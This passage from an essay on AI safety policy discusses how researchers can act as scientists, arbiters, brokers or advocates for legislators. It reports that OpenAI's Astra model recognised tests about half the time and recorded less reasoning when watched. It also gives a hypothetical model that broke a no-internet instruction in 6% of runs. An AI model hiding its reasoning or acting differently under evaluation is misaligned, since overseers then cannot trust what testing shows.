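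The two groups now differ mainly over details, such as which developers the rules should cover. Casper and colleagues would decide who must register by how much money or computing power it took to train a model. Bommasani's group warned against relying entirely on such crude measures. Casper and colleagues called the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is a value judgment, and a small developer who has to fill in the forms may not share it.

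The group also suggested agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about whether models will soon help novices make weapons could still agree on what to do if a trial shows that models do.

Narayanan, who belonged to Bommasani's group, has been more sceptical in his work with Kapoor. In 2024 they published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They considered three ways to justify an estimate that AI will cause human extinction:

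- Forecasters can reason from past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI.
- They can reason from a theory, as astronomers do about asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
- They can rely on judgment, but then they are guessing, and their guesses differ enormously.

In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. Track records don't show whom to believe. Kapoor and Narayanan imagined two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better.

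The disagreement can change a policy decision. Suppose a legislator thinks that failing to prevent extinction would be 200 times as bad as imposing limits that turn out to be unnecessary. If the limits would work, then by the same arithmetic as for the declining bird, she should impose them when the risk is above about 0.5%. She would therefore impose them if she accepted the AI experts' median estimate, but not if she accepted the forecasters'.

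Kapoor and Narayanan would tell her to use neither. They argued that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify them. This is also a position on inductive risk, because they treat needless restriction as the mistake to guard against. Someone who feared extinction more than needless restriction would ask the companies to show that their models were safe. Kapoor and Narayanan stated their preference openly, so they were not stealth advocates.

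In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could be so confident about what would raise that risk if nobody can estimate it. The objection is fair to the essay as published, though they had promised to defend the claim in a later one.

In their 2026 essay, they said restrictions need stronger justification when they are meant to prevent harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who are not directly responsible, or bypass normal lawmaking. They preferred making society more resilient, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. They thought controls on access could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only that far behind the best ones.

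They still saw transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research as common ground with people who fear AI more. Trahan and Obernolte's bill in Congress includes some of these measures. The bill's July 2026 version required developers to report critical incidents, undergo audits and publish safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Researchers can recommend such measures without first agreeing on the probability of extinction, but this is still advocacy because somebody has to pay for the audits.

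### Where the comparison fails

Many AI safety researchers work for companies that new laws would regulate. Lackey compared the scientist's problem to that of a stock analyst in the research unit of a brokerage firm, and the comparison fits these researchers better than it fits most salmon biologists. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so some of its researchers may now have savings that depend on its share price.

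This makes the arbiter's role especially hard. A legislator can allow for a company researcher's interest when he gives an opinion on a bill, but she can't easily do so when he answers a factual question, because she doesn't know whether his interest has changed the answer.

It also makes advocacy look suspicious, even when a researcher asks for stricter rules. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answered the charge that companies exaggerate the danger for profit by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is good evidence that the fear did not start as a sales tactic, but poor evidence of how great the danger is, for the reasons Kapoor and Narayanan gave. It also does not show why a company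 supports a particular rule.

Companies also hold much of the evidence. A biologist can count the salmon below a dam even if its owner objects, but outsiders cannot test a model that a company has not released. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate over six days. They produced a 91-page report, but the newsletter Platformer noted that OpenAI did not have to make this level of detail public. Limited access makes it harder for outsiders to be pure scientists, because nobody can repeat a study without the data, or arbiters, because they may not know the answers to the questions they are asked.

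The harms at issue in AI safety are partly forecasts. So are many in conservation, but biologists have watched other species decline, and nobody has watched AI cause a global catastrophe. Smaller failures have already happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. An arbiter can describe those incidents, but if a legislator asks about extinction, the arbiter may have to say that nobody knows. An honest broker can estimate what each policy would cost companies, but would have to guess at its effect on catastrophic risk or leave that out.

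Finally, AI safety is younger and less settled than ecology, and its tests may not measure what researchers want to know. Wolves may hide from a surveyor, but they don't behave better because they recognise a survey, as an AI model might. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

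The lack of agreement causes the most difficulty for brokers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) said in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. Ranchers and wolf enthusiasts can use the same table of options even if they want different things from it, but people who disagree about whether AI will soon outthink everyone may reject each other's tables.

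### One test result, five answers

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same programming task 100 times and tells it not to connect to the internet. The model connects anyway in six runs. A legislator considering a bill on AI testing asks five people about the result.

- The pure scientist says, "My paper reports 6 forbidden connections in 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. The test and the data are online."
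- The legislator asks the science arbiter what would happen if an office used the model for this task 50 times. He says, "At a rate of 6%, there is about a 95% chance of at least one forbidden connection. If the true rate is 2%, the chance is closer to two in three. I can't tell you about other tasks, and the model may behave differently outside a test."
- The honest broker says, "You could leave testing to the companies, make them publish their results, require an outside test before release, or ban any model that breaks instructions more often than a limit you choose. Here is what we expect each to cost and prevent, and here is where we have no good estimate."
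- The open advocate says, "You should require an outside test before release. The 6% is a finding. That it is too high for software in hospitals is my opinion, and you should know that my employer sells such tests."
- The stealth advocate says, "The evidence shows that this model is not safe to release."

A stealth advocate on the other side could use the same accurate result to say, "The evidence shows that the model is reliable, because it followed its instructions in 94% of runs."

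The pure scientist made choices too. If the model tried to connect in three more runs but failed, she had to decide whether to count those runs, which would have raised the rate from 6% to 9%. She should report both figures. The legislator might also ask how often human programmers break the same rule. Bommasani's group would want to know too, because it thinks policy should focus on the risk that AI adds to existing risks. If programmers also broke the rule 6% of the time, the result would be less alarming, though a company can run a model far more often than it can ask a person to do the same task.

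### What each role requires

The table lists what each speaker needs to be credible to legislators and how far different employers allow it. It describes typical cases, so individuals may do better or worse.

| Role | Conditions | Company staff | Academics | Independent evaluators | Advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Can publish unwelcome results; others can check the data | Only if the employer agrees | Can publish, but often lack the data | As far as their access agreements allow | Can publish, but have little data of their own |
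| Science arbiter | Has the evidence; has no stake in the answer | Have the evidence and a large stake | Have less evidence and usually a smaller stake | Have some evidence, but need companies' goodwill | Have little inside evidence and a policy to defend |
| Honest broker | Works with people who hold different values; includes options they dislike | Not on their own | As members of a mixed committee | Mainly for technical options | Not on their own |
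| Open advocate | States values and interests; can disagree with the employer or funder | Can state them, but may risk their jobs by disagreeing | Yes, if they disclose their funding | Yes, but may lose access or their standing as arbiters | Yes, if they give their real reasons and their funders allow it |

Stealth advocates have no row because their credibility depends on the legislator not knowing what they are doing.

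Academics are less independent than the table may suggest. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for or received money from big technology companies. An academic can also play several roles. David Krueger, one of Casper's co-authors, helped set up Britain's AI institute and thinks AI threatens civilisation, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* A legislator who asks him for a fact may wonder whether he is answering as an arbiter or as an advocate, so he would need to tell her.

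Independent evaluators need to be close enough to a company to see its evidence, but not so close that they stop criticising it. Under Dario Amodei's proposal, they would have offices, badges and laptops at the company. This would help them find problems, but unless the law guarantees their access, the company could revoke it, which gives the company some power over them. Mowshowitz called the evaluators OpenAI later accepted "somewhat embedded". There are also few independent evaluators, and METR has what the podcast ChinaTalk called a "monopoly on trust", so a single bad mistake by METR could leave legislators without an evaluator they believe.

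Evaluators have the most to lose by recommending policies. The experiments on advocacy and trust, mostly about climate scientists, suggest that a scientist can often recommend a policy without losing the public's trust. But they did not test how legislators react, or how companies do when they can refuse access to an evaluator whose recommendations they dislike.

Advocacy groups can meet the conditions for open advocacy more easily than the others, because their listeners already expect a recommendation. But legislators and voters may judge them by who they associate with as well as by their arguments. On ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun said that many people on the left had long distrusted AI safety advocates, whom they saw as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the AI companies. A group that disclosed every donor might still have to persuade these people that it wasn't working for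 the industry it wanted to regulate.
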